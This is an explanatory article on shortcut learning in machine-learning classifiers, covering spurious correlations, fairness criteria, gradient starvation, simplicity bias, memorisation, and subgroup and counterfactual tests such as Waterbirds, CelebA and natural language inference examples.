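# Shortcut learning in classifiers and counterfactual tests for bias

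## What is a shortcut, and when does it make a classifier unfair?

Shortcut learning is a common fault in which a machine learning system relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answers in its training data. The system makes mistakes when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. Researchers have found this fault in programs that diagnose pneumonia, recognise animals and screen job applicants. It becomes a question of fairness when the people the system misclassifies because of the cue belong mostly to one group.

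Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a few classes, such as "disease" or "healthy" for an X-ray, or "cow" or "camel" for a photograph. To train a classifier, developers collect examples already marked with the correct class, called the label, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The developers then run the program on a test set, examples they held back from training, and report the share it classifies correctly. This share, the average accuracy, is a single number that covers all kinds of examples. Developers usually create the training and test sets by randomly splitting one collection, so any oddity in one set is also in the other.

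In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons as a toy example. In every training image, a star stood at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes could stand anywhere, because it had learned location. Three of the same researchers stress in an essay, The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, that nothing in the training images favours shape over location. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller.

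A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the cue it uses no longer goes with the label. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from rules that fail even on the training data and from ordinary overfitting, where a rule fits the training data but fails on held-back examples. A shortcut works on both, so testing on a random split of the data cannot expose it. It fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works.

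An older name for this is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof for German audiences in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

### Spurious correlations

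A model has learned a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, which is an association between an attribute and the label that holds in the dataset, but not because of what the task is about. Attributes are properties of an input other than its label, such as the background of a photograph or the age of a patient. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) define spurious correlations more precisely, in terms of the task. Someone first decides which features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a correlation between the label and any other feature then counts as spurious. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation without the model learning to rely on it.

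Steinmann and colleagues trace spurious correlations to two sources. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water, for example, so a classifier can often identify them from the background instead of the bird. Others come from how people collected the data, as would happen if every waterbird photograph carried a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph did. A larger dataset of the same kind would still contain both types of correlation.

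Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the webbed feet the spurious one. In practice, researchers use the word "spurious" loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, coded 287 papers, some under several headings. In 44%, a correlation counted as spurious because it did not carry over to new data, in 36% because it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% because it did harm, and in 18% because a human would not use it. Only 4% relied on the causal definition that statisticians use. Researchers also disagree about formal definitions. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) requires that a spurious attribute be non-predictive of the label, but Steinmann and colleagues object that a cue can match the label perfectly in a dataset and still be spurious.

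Harm is best left out of the definition. If a correlation had to be harmful to count, the question of whether a given shortcut is unfair would answer itself. (Some work on age and race in medical images does use a narrower definition of "shortcut", which takes the effect on fairness into account.)

### The portable X-ray machine

Suppose a hospital has a fixed X-ray machine and a portable one, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move. The hospital's training set holds 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 of diseased patients and 500 of healthy ones. Staff used the portable machine for 450 of the diseased images and 50 of the healthy ones. The two labels and two machines divide the images into four cells, where a cell is all the examples that share one label and one value of the attribute, here the machine.

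A classifier could use the rule "portable means disease", or it could use a real sign in the lungs, which gives the right answer 85% of the time in every cell.

| Cell | Training X-rays | Portable rule correct | Lung sign correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, portable | 450 | 100% | 85% |
| Diseased, fixed | 50 | 0% | 85% |
| Healthy, portable | 50 | 0% | 85% |
| Healthy, fixed | 450 | 100% | 85% |
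| All | 1,000 | 90% | 85% |

A classifier trained only for average accuracy will learn to use the machine rather than the lung sign, because the machine gives 90% accuracy and the lung sign gives 85%. A random test set from the same hospital will also favor the machine. But the portable rule is wrong about every patient in the two cells that break the pattern, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy in the cell where it does worst, is 0%. The lung sign's is 85%. In a hospital that chose machines without regard to illness and had equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, the portable rule would be right half the time.

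The term "worst-group accuracy" comes from papers that call a cell a "group", which is easily confused with a group of people. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use "group" this way. They point out that the data developers use to choose between models often contain the same spurious correlation, so the accuracy figure remains misleadingly high during model selection too. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measures the damage as the error rate in the worst cell minus the average error rate. This is 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90 for the portable rule and zero for the lung sign. The paper studies AI agents that choose between searching the web and running code. In training, a formatting cue accompanied the factual questions that required a search. When the researchers added the cue to a mathematics question, the agent searched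 the web.

A case similar to the X-ray example occurred in real hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

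That drop could have had several causes, so Zech and colleagues ran a controlled version. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on patients from the two training hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. The stronger spurious correlation raised the first score and lowered the second. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so those scores are imprecise, but the design makes it hard to attribute the changes to anything except the link between hospital and disease.

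Zech and colleagues also suggest that a network might learn to give scans from portable machines a higher probability of pneumonia. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Because many hospitals use portable scanners in this way, they add, the rule might hold up well at new sites and still be of little use to a doctor. A good result at a second hospital therefore does not rule out this shortcut, and a classifier that relies on it would still fail patients who don't fit the pattern at any hospital. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* offers a similar hypothesis for COVID-19, that if one machine served a dedicated COVID ward, a classifier could predict the label from that machine's signature in the image.

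### From wrong answers to unequal ones

Suppose a second hospital adopts the classifier. Staff there use the portable machine for 60% of healthy older patients, many of whom have trouble standing, and for 20% of healthy younger ones. The portable rule labels everyone examined with that machine as diseased.

The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom a classifier calls diseased. Here it is 60% for older patients and 20% for younger ones, an error-rate gap of 40 percentage points. The false negative rate is the share of diseased people whom it calls healthy, which for this rule is the share of diseased patients whom staff put on the fixed machine. The gap in false positive rates arose even though age was never an input. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that leaving a protected attribute out of the inputs is not a safeguard,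 because other features often reveal it. If the classifier had used the lung sign, and the sign had been equally reliable at both ages, the false positive rate would have been 15% for both groups.

Whether a gap counts as unfair depends on what one thinks should be equal. Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds, which requires that the prediction not depend on the group among people with the same true label. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, a requirement the portable rule does not meet.

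A different criterion, demographic parity (equal selection rates), requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group, whatever the true labels are. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched. They also object that it rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs.

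Calibration by group applies to scores rather than yes-or-no answers. In each group, about 30% of the people who receive a score of 0.3 should turn out to have the condition. A doctor can then interpret a given score the same way for every patient.

These demands can conflict even when no shortcut is involved. The lung sign is right 85% of the time for both diseased and healthy people of every age. Suppose half of the older patients have the disease but only a tenth of the younger ones. Then the sign flags 425 diseased and 75 healthy people per thousand older patients, and 85 diseased and 135 healthy people per thousand younger patients. Equalized odds holds exactly, but the selection rates are 50% for older patients and 22% for younger ones. A flagged older patient has an 85% chance of having the disease, compared with 39% for a flagged younger patient.

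Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not depend on the particular numbers. A score calibrated within each group can also give the truly positive members of each group the same average score, and likewise the truly negative members, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate. If these conditions hold approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the underlying rates nearly equal. This conflict arose in the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States. Critics showed that its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants, while defenders showed that it was about equally well calibrated for both. The two findings are consistent.

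### Shortcuts without unfairness, and unfairness without shortcuts

The portable rule produces unequal error rates because the classifier relies on the machine and, among people with the same true label, staff use the portable machine more for one age group than for the other. Without the second condition, the error rates would be equal. If a third hospital used the portable machine for 30% of its healthy patients at every age, and its rate of use for diseased patients also didn't vary with age, the false positive rate would be 30% for young and old. The classifier would then satisfy equalized odds, but it would rely on the shortcut as much as before and would still be a poor way to diagnose patients.

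For the same reason, low worst-group accuracy is not necessarily evidence of unfairness. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that worst-group accuracy can serve as a fairness measure, which makes sense when a sensitive attribute such as race defines the groups. When the type of machine defines them, an accuracy of 0% in one group doesn't show which people are in that group.

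An error-rate gap does not show that a classifier is using a shortcut. Older patients could also get more false alarms because a sign is fainter in older lungs. Hardt and colleagues proved that their own measure, and all others that use only predictions, true outcomes and group membership, cannot distinguish between some situations that arise in different ways and that people might judge differently. Finding the cause of a gap takes other evidence, such as what happens when the cue changes.

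Geirhos and colleagues say that shortcuts explain some but not all unfair algorithmic decisions. Their example is a hiring tool that Amazon developed, which favoured men. Even without applicants' names, it could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. This is a less clear case of a shortcut than the portable machine, because the tool learned from past human decisions. If recruiters had favoured men, the preference was already in the labels, and a model that reproduced them perfectly would have been unfair too.

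Biased labels can make a program unfair even when it uses no shortcut, as happened in the allocation of medical care. American health systems picked patients for extra care using a commercial risk score that predicted future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that Black patients were less likely to get a place than white patients with equal need, because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on equally sick Black patients. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the score predicted costs equally well for both groups. An auditor who treated spending as the correct label could therefore have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues made the selection fairer and more accurate by changing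 the label from spending to a more direct measure of need.

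## Why does training on skewed data produce shortcuts?

A dataset becomes skewed through decisions about whom to include, how to record each input and how to label it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs often used as a test case, *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) counts 1,387 blond men among 162,000 examples, so most of the blond people in a hair-colour classifier's training data are women. The portable X-ray machine is an example of skewed recording, because staff chose the machine based on how ill the patient was. Pooling data from hospitals with different disease rates, as in the pneumonia study, has a similar effect.

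Skewed labels are harder to notice. Suppose radiologists can see that a blurry image came from a portable machine, and are more likely to write "pneumonia" because they know such patients are usually very ill. Images from portable machines will then be labelled "pneumonia" more often, even among patients who are equally sick. Test images labelled the same way contain the same error, so dividing them into cells would not expose it.

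### What average loss rewards

During training, an algorithm computes a loss for each example, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. It then adjusts the classifier to reduce the average loss, so each cell counts in proportion to its size. In the earlier X-ray dataset, the machine and the label agree for 900 of the 1,000 images. Lowering the loss by the same amount per image therefore reduces the average nine times as much in those two cells as in the other two.

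Even a perfect learning algorithm with access to both cues would make the same decisions as the portable rule, because the most accurate rule for this dataset follows the machine whenever the two cues disagree. The classifier can't use the lung sign only for the exceptions, since nothing in an image marks it as an exception. Among patients with portable images, the lung sign is missing in 15% of the 450 who are diseased, about 68 people, and in 85% of the 50 who are healthy, about 43. Most portable images without the sign therefore come from diseased patients, so the most accurate rule labels them all diseased.

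*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression with many inputs involves a trade-off between low dependence on the spurious feature and low test loss. Some dependence can therefore improve performance on data like the training data.

This explanation fails if the real sign is the better cue. If the lung sign were right 95% of the time, the portable images without it would come from about 23 diseased patients and 48 healthy ones, so the most accurate rule would follow the lung sign. Average loss would no longer favour the shortcut, but neural networks can learn a shortcut even then.

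### The preference for simple features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could control the complexity of each cue. They measured complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as the cue allows. A simple cue might need one piece, while a more complex cue, in which the two classes alternated in seven bands along a line, needs six.

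In one experiment, a classifier could reach 95% accuracy using only the simple cue, or 100% using any one of the complex cues. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached about 95% on test data. When the researchers shuffled the simple cue between examples, accuracy dropped to 50%, the level expected from guessing. The networks could learn the complex cues, because they reached 100% when the simple cue was absent. A search over training settings did not change the result.

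The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to each photograph, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Several standard image networks got every example right using only the digit, and shuffling the photographs did not change their answers. One of these networks could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

The paper proves that a network with one hidden layer, given two cues that both predict the label perfectly, learns to rely almost entirely on the simpler one. Its experiments on artificial data also show that a network can rely on a simple cue even when a complex one is *more accurate*, but the proof doesn't cover this case. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier ways of measuring this preference for simple cues depended on carefully controlled datasets.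 It also describes the preference as present before training starts, which suggests that the network's design is partly responsible.

### How learning one cue slows the learning of another

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a process in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Logistic regression is enough to show how this happens.

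The label y is +1 for diseased patients and −1 for healthy ones. The classifier receives two inputs. The real sign of disease always matches the label and has the value b·y, where b is its strength. The shortcut has strength B. Its value is B·y for most patients and −B·y for the exceptions, who make up a share λ of all patients. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts disease if the score is positive. Both weights start at zero.

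The margin m is the score multiplied by y. It is positive when the prediction is correct, and larger when the classifier is more confident. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)). Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss. Differentiating the loss shows that each example changes a weight in proportion to

σ(−m) × y × input, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

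The factor σ(−m) determines how much an example still contributes. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4, so an example that the classifier already gets right with confidence contributes almost nothing. Averaging over all the examples gives the two updates:

- real sign: b × [(1 − λ)·σ(−m) for ordinary examples + λ·σ(−m) for exceptions]
- shortcut: B × [(1 − λ)·σ(−m) for ordinary examples − λ·σ(−m) for exceptions]

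At the start every margin is zero, so the updates are b/2 for the real sign and B(1 − 2λ)/2 for the shortcut. The shortcut's weight grows faster if B(1 − 2λ) is greater than b. With 10% exceptions, this happens for any shortcut more than 1.25 times as strong as the real sign, even though the real sign is never wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the same condition in its theory. In a test on artificial data with a linear model, the highest loss among the exceptions changed sharply depending on whether the condition held.

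If the shortcut is so strong that the classifier learns it before the real sign's weight has changed much, ordinary examples have some margin v and exceptions have −v. The shortcut's weight stops growing when the two terms in its update cancel, which happens at v = log((1 − λ)/λ). The update to the real sign's weight is then b × 2λ(1 − λ), compared with b/2 at the start.

| Share of exceptions | Margin of ordinary examples | σ(−m) for ordinary examples | Update to the real sign, compared with the start |
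|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.10 | 36% |
| 1.8% | 4.0 | 0.018 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.4% |

Half of the remaining update comes from the exceptions, however few there are. The classifier now learns very little about the real sign from the ordinary examples, although they all contain it.

In this model, starvation only delays learning. The update to the real sign is always positive, so with enough steps the classifier will also get the exceptions right. But the delay grows with the skew, and developers may stop training before that happens.

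*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a stronger result for a neural network with one hidden layer and the same loss. The correct label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input is informative alone, while a third input usually gives the label directly. The network learns to use the third input first, and exponentially fast, which then suppresses learning of the real rule. With roughly enough training to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut gives the right label and 0% on examples where it doesn't.

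The proof assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised analysis of a single neuron. In that analysis, the shortcut settles at the same margin, log((1 − λ)/λ), before the real rule overtakes it. In simulations with enough exceptions, some neurons eventually learned the real rule while others kept the shortcut.

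Pezeshki and colleagues had earlier proved a version of this result for very wide networks, whose behaviour during training is close to linear. If two features are coupled and one is stronger, strengthening that one further reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The effect lasts because the loss in their proof includes a penalty on large weights, which stops the weights from growing indefinitely.

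On CelebA, a deep network that classified hair colour was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time on blond men. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour usually indicates the label, a deep network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on a test where the colours mostly indicated the wrong label. A network trained on the same digits in grey scored 73.0%.

If starvation caused these failures, keeping the margins small should help, because ordinary examples would keep contributing to training. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, and accuracy rose to 68.4% on Colored MNIST with reversed colours and 83.2% on blond men in CelebA. The Colored MNIST network still learned colour, but it also learned the digits' shapes. This is good evidence that starvation matters in deep networks. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers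 tuned the colour experiment using the test condition itself and the CelebA version had four settings to tune.

### Memorising the exceptions

In the logistic example, the classifier eventually learns the real sign from the exceptions. A large network can instead memorise the exceptions using details peculiar to each image, which reduces their loss without the network learning anything that applies to new patients. The σ(−m) of each exception then falls as well, and the exceptions stop counteracting the shortcut.

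*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that training favours whichever solution requires less memorisation. In the X-ray dataset, a classifier using the portable rule would have to memorise 100 exceptions to get every training image right, while one using the lung sign, which is wrong 15% of the time, would have to memorise 150. The portable rule's advantage grows as its exceptions become rarer or the lung sign becomes noisier.

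To test the effect of size, they trained networks of different widths on CelebA and weighted the examples so that each cell counted equally. The smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. The largest networks fitted every training example, including the blond men, but their worst-group accuracy on new images was below 40%. Average accuracy improved with size. The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land.

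Larger models had lower worst-group accuracy than small ones only when training gave the exceptions more weight. Without that weighting, accuracy on the worst group was poor at both sizes. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so giving them more weight forces it to use the real sign. A large model can memorise them even with the extra weight, so it can still rely on the shortcut. Memorisation therefore better explains why this common remedy fails in large models than why shortcuts arise.

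Sagawa and colleagues proved their claim for a linear model with many extra noise inputs, which it can use to memorise. If there are at least 2,000 ordinary examples for each exception, and the shortcut is much less noisy than the real sign, the model's worst-group accuracy is at most one third. A model without the noise inputs can exceed three quarters. CelebA is far less skewed than this, but an experiment on it supports the explanation under realistic conditions. When the researchers discarded ordinary examples until all the CelebA cells were equal in size, leaving 3.4% of the data, a large network reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy. A model that used the real sign would have fewer examples to memorise in this smaller dataset.

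More recent work looks for memorisation inside the network. In *FairDropout* (2025), researchers switched off the neurons that mattered most for individual CelebA training images. It took fewer neurons to change the prediction for a blond man than for someone in another group. Switching those neurons off also reduced worst-group accuracy on the training set less, as expected if they stored particular images rather than a general rule about blond men. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) similarly found that altering a small set of neurons greatly reduced accuracy on the exceptions but barely affected the majority.

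*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) cites earlier findings that memorising rare examples can improve accuracy on similar rare cases in the test set. Memorisation does harm here because, once the model has memorised the exceptions, training no longer pushes it to learn a rule that would work for all of them.

### Predictivity and availability

In the logistic example, the strengths b and B were given. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied what makes a cue strong in practice. They distinguished predictivity, how reliably a cue indicates the label, from availability, how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. A cue can be available because it has large numerical values, covers many pixels, or takes little processing to recover.

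They generated data with two cues and compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data. The comparison is needed because the best classifier may itself use the shortcut to some extent, as in the X-ray dataset. Networks relied on the more available cue more than the best classifier did, and if that cue was available enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive than the other. This bias increased with the number of layers.

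In one image test, the colours of a circle and a square each helped predict the label. When the circle was larger, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on it too much, even if its colour was less reliable than the square's. Networks often learn backgrounds, perhaps because backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. When Hermann and colleagues shrank the background in Waterbirds pictures or removed its colour, accuracy improved on birds in the wrong setting.

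In their theory, a network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's availability and μ is a measure of its predictivity. For cues that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is about 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue is about 1.24 times as available. The proof replaces the network with an approximation and assumes little noise, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in a ninth derivative, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

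### Where the explanations disagree

Researchers disagree about whether shortcuts require a nonlinear network. Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models and proved that, under their assumptions, availability has no effect on them. Lim, Kim and Moon proved in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) that linear networks can still rely too heavily on a shortcut when the cells differ in size.

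These results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues changed how easy a cue was to extract, while Lim and colleagues changed how many examples contained it. In the simplest case Lim and colleagues analyse, the typical inputs of different clusters are unrelated and have length 1. The direction of a cluster with a share p of the data then gets a weight of p/(noise + p), where noise is the average variation within clusters. Clusters with 45% and 5% of the data get weights of 0.47 and 0.09 when the noise is 0.5, but 0.98 and 0.83 when it is 0.01. The large cluster therefore dominates only if examples vary a lot within clusters, as real images do.

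Lim and colleagues also dispute how much of the problem comes from the loss function. Some earlier work blamed the usual loss because it keeps falling as margins grow, and Pezeshki and colleagues used a penalty meant to counter this. As that penalty becomes very strong, however, a linear network learns the same decision boundary as one trained on squared error, and that boundary can also depend on the shortcut. The penalty can therefore help a great deal, as it did on CelebA, without removing every cause.

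Whether a classifier learns a shortcut can also depend on how much data it has. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to encode the labels given the rule's predictions. The first part is fixed, while the second grows with the dataset. Suppose the real rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.3 bits per example. The shortcut then gives the shorter total description up to 3,000 examples, and the real rule does after that.

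Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and small watermarks. As the dataset grew, networks switched from using colour to using digit shape, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. But when the watermarks predicted the label better than the digits did, even more data led the networks to use the watermarks. More data of the same kind therefore helps only if the intended feature predicts the label better than the shortcut does, and it can later lead networks to learn a complicated shortcut.

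A dataset large enough to teach the real rule on its own may be too small when a shortcut is also present. Shah and colleagues' networks kept the 95% cue even though they had enough data to learn the perfect cues separately. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof implies the same.

Most of the theory describes networks that start from random weights, but developers now often start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general dataset. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, so that a network could abandon a simple shortcut with less data, but their experiments did not test this. Hermann and colleagues found that backgrounds still had an effect in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Lim and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds and CelebA, a pretrained ResNet-18 learned labels based on the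 shortcut more easily than the true labels. So pretraining does not eliminate shortcut learning, at least in small image networks.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a model's preference for simple functions can widen accuracy gaps between groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. This can happen just because one group's examples are harder for the model to learn.

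## How do controlled subsets reveal a shortcut?

The basic test for a shortcut is to group the test examples by label and attribute and compare accuracy across the groups, as in the portable X-ray example. This works only if someone has identified the attribute and recorded its value for every example. Otherwise, researchers first have to search for the cue.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (two kinds of forest) from another. They also divided CelebA into cells by hair colour (the label) and gender (the attribute). *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of images in each cell.

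| Dataset | Cell | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
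| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on each dataset until its accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% in every group, so comparing groups on those images would not have revealed a problem. On test images, average accuracy was 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively.

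Average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the worst group. Stopping training on Waterbirds after a single pass through the data lowered average accuracy by only 3.5 points, to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the test images, so an error rate of 59% among them adds just half a point to the overall error rate.

Two papers could report quite different Waterbirds averages for the same classifier, depending on how they weight the test set. Sagawa and colleagues put equal numbers of each type of bird on land and water in the test set. To report an average for data like the training data, they weighted each combination of bird and background by its share of the training set. If the worst combination is waterbirds on land, its 40% error rate adds 0.5 points to the weighted error rate, but would add 4.4 points without the weights.

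A low score in one cell can also mean that its examples are hard to classify. Waterbirds largely avoids this problem because the researchers chose the backgrounds and could put the same kinds of bird on both water and land. If accuracy on waterbirds drops when the background changes from water to land, the background is the likely reason. The comparison is less clean in CelebA, because blond men may also differ from blond women in hair length or shade, and their hair-colour labels may be less reliable.

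A low score also does not show where a model learned the shortcut. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had an average accuracy of 75.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% on Waterbirds without any training on that dataset. The skew in the Waterbirds training set cannot explain that gap, although a similar skew in CLIP's own training data might.

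High and similar accuracy in every cell is more conclusive because it rules out heavy reliance on the tested attribute, at least for inputs like those in the test. It doesn't rule out reliance on some other attribute. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) therefore also uses UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues. A model can't do well in every cell if it relies heavily on either cue. But each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells. Ten attributes and a yes-or-no label would produce 2,048 cells, many of them nearly empty.

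### How little a small cell settles

If the Waterbirds test set had the same 95-to-5 split as the training set, only about 64 of its 1,284 waterbirds would be on land. Suppose a cell has 50 examples and the classifier gets 30 of them right, an accuracy of 60%. One common 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of examples and z is 1.96. Here it runs from 46% to 72%. The result is consistent with guessing and also with being right almost three quarters of the time. If a second cell of 50 had an accuracy of 70%, the interval for the difference would run from about −9 to 29 points, so the test couldn't show which cell was worse.

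Small subsets can still establish large gaps. The CelebA accuracy of 41.1% on 180 blond men has a confidence interval of 34% to 48%, far below the average of 94.8%. With 642 waterbirds on land, a score of 60% has an interval of 56% to 64%. These intervals account only for chance variation in which images are in the test set. Retraining the same network could also change the score.

A simpler textbook formula leaves out the z² terms and works badly when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If the classifier got all 50 examples right, this formula would put the true accuracy at exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 93% to 100%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the simple formula can understate uncertainty in small groups and so produce false findings of a difference. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing subgroups in medical imaging,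 uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and lets users exclude groups below a minimum size.

Picking out the worst cell can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If its true accuracy is 80% in each of four cells, and each cell has 50 test examples, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 74%. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) found this effect in a related measure, how often a set of candidate labels includes the correct one. The target was 90%, and the worst of four cells averaged between 85.6% and 88.4%. In simulations with the same sample sizes, a procedure with no fault scored about the same.

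The more groups a researcher compares, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes it harder to detect a real failure in a small group.

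### Sentences in which the cue misleads

When a subset has too few examples, researchers can create new ones in which the suspected cue points to the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) guarantees the truth of another (the hypothesis). When it does, the correct label is "entailment".

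"Right for the Wrong Reasons" proposes three rules that models might use to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis. The broadest is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. Under this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would wrongly entail "The doctor paid the actor". A narrower rule accepts only an unbroken run of words from the premise, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". The narrowest accepts only a complete grammatical unit from the premise, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept".

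These rules usually work on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs used to train such models. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that supported the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule was right 89% of the time when it applied. A model may not have learned much even from the exceptions, because 133 of them had a negation in the premise that was missing from the hypothesis. A model could handle those pairs with another shortcut, treating such a negation as a sign of contradiction.

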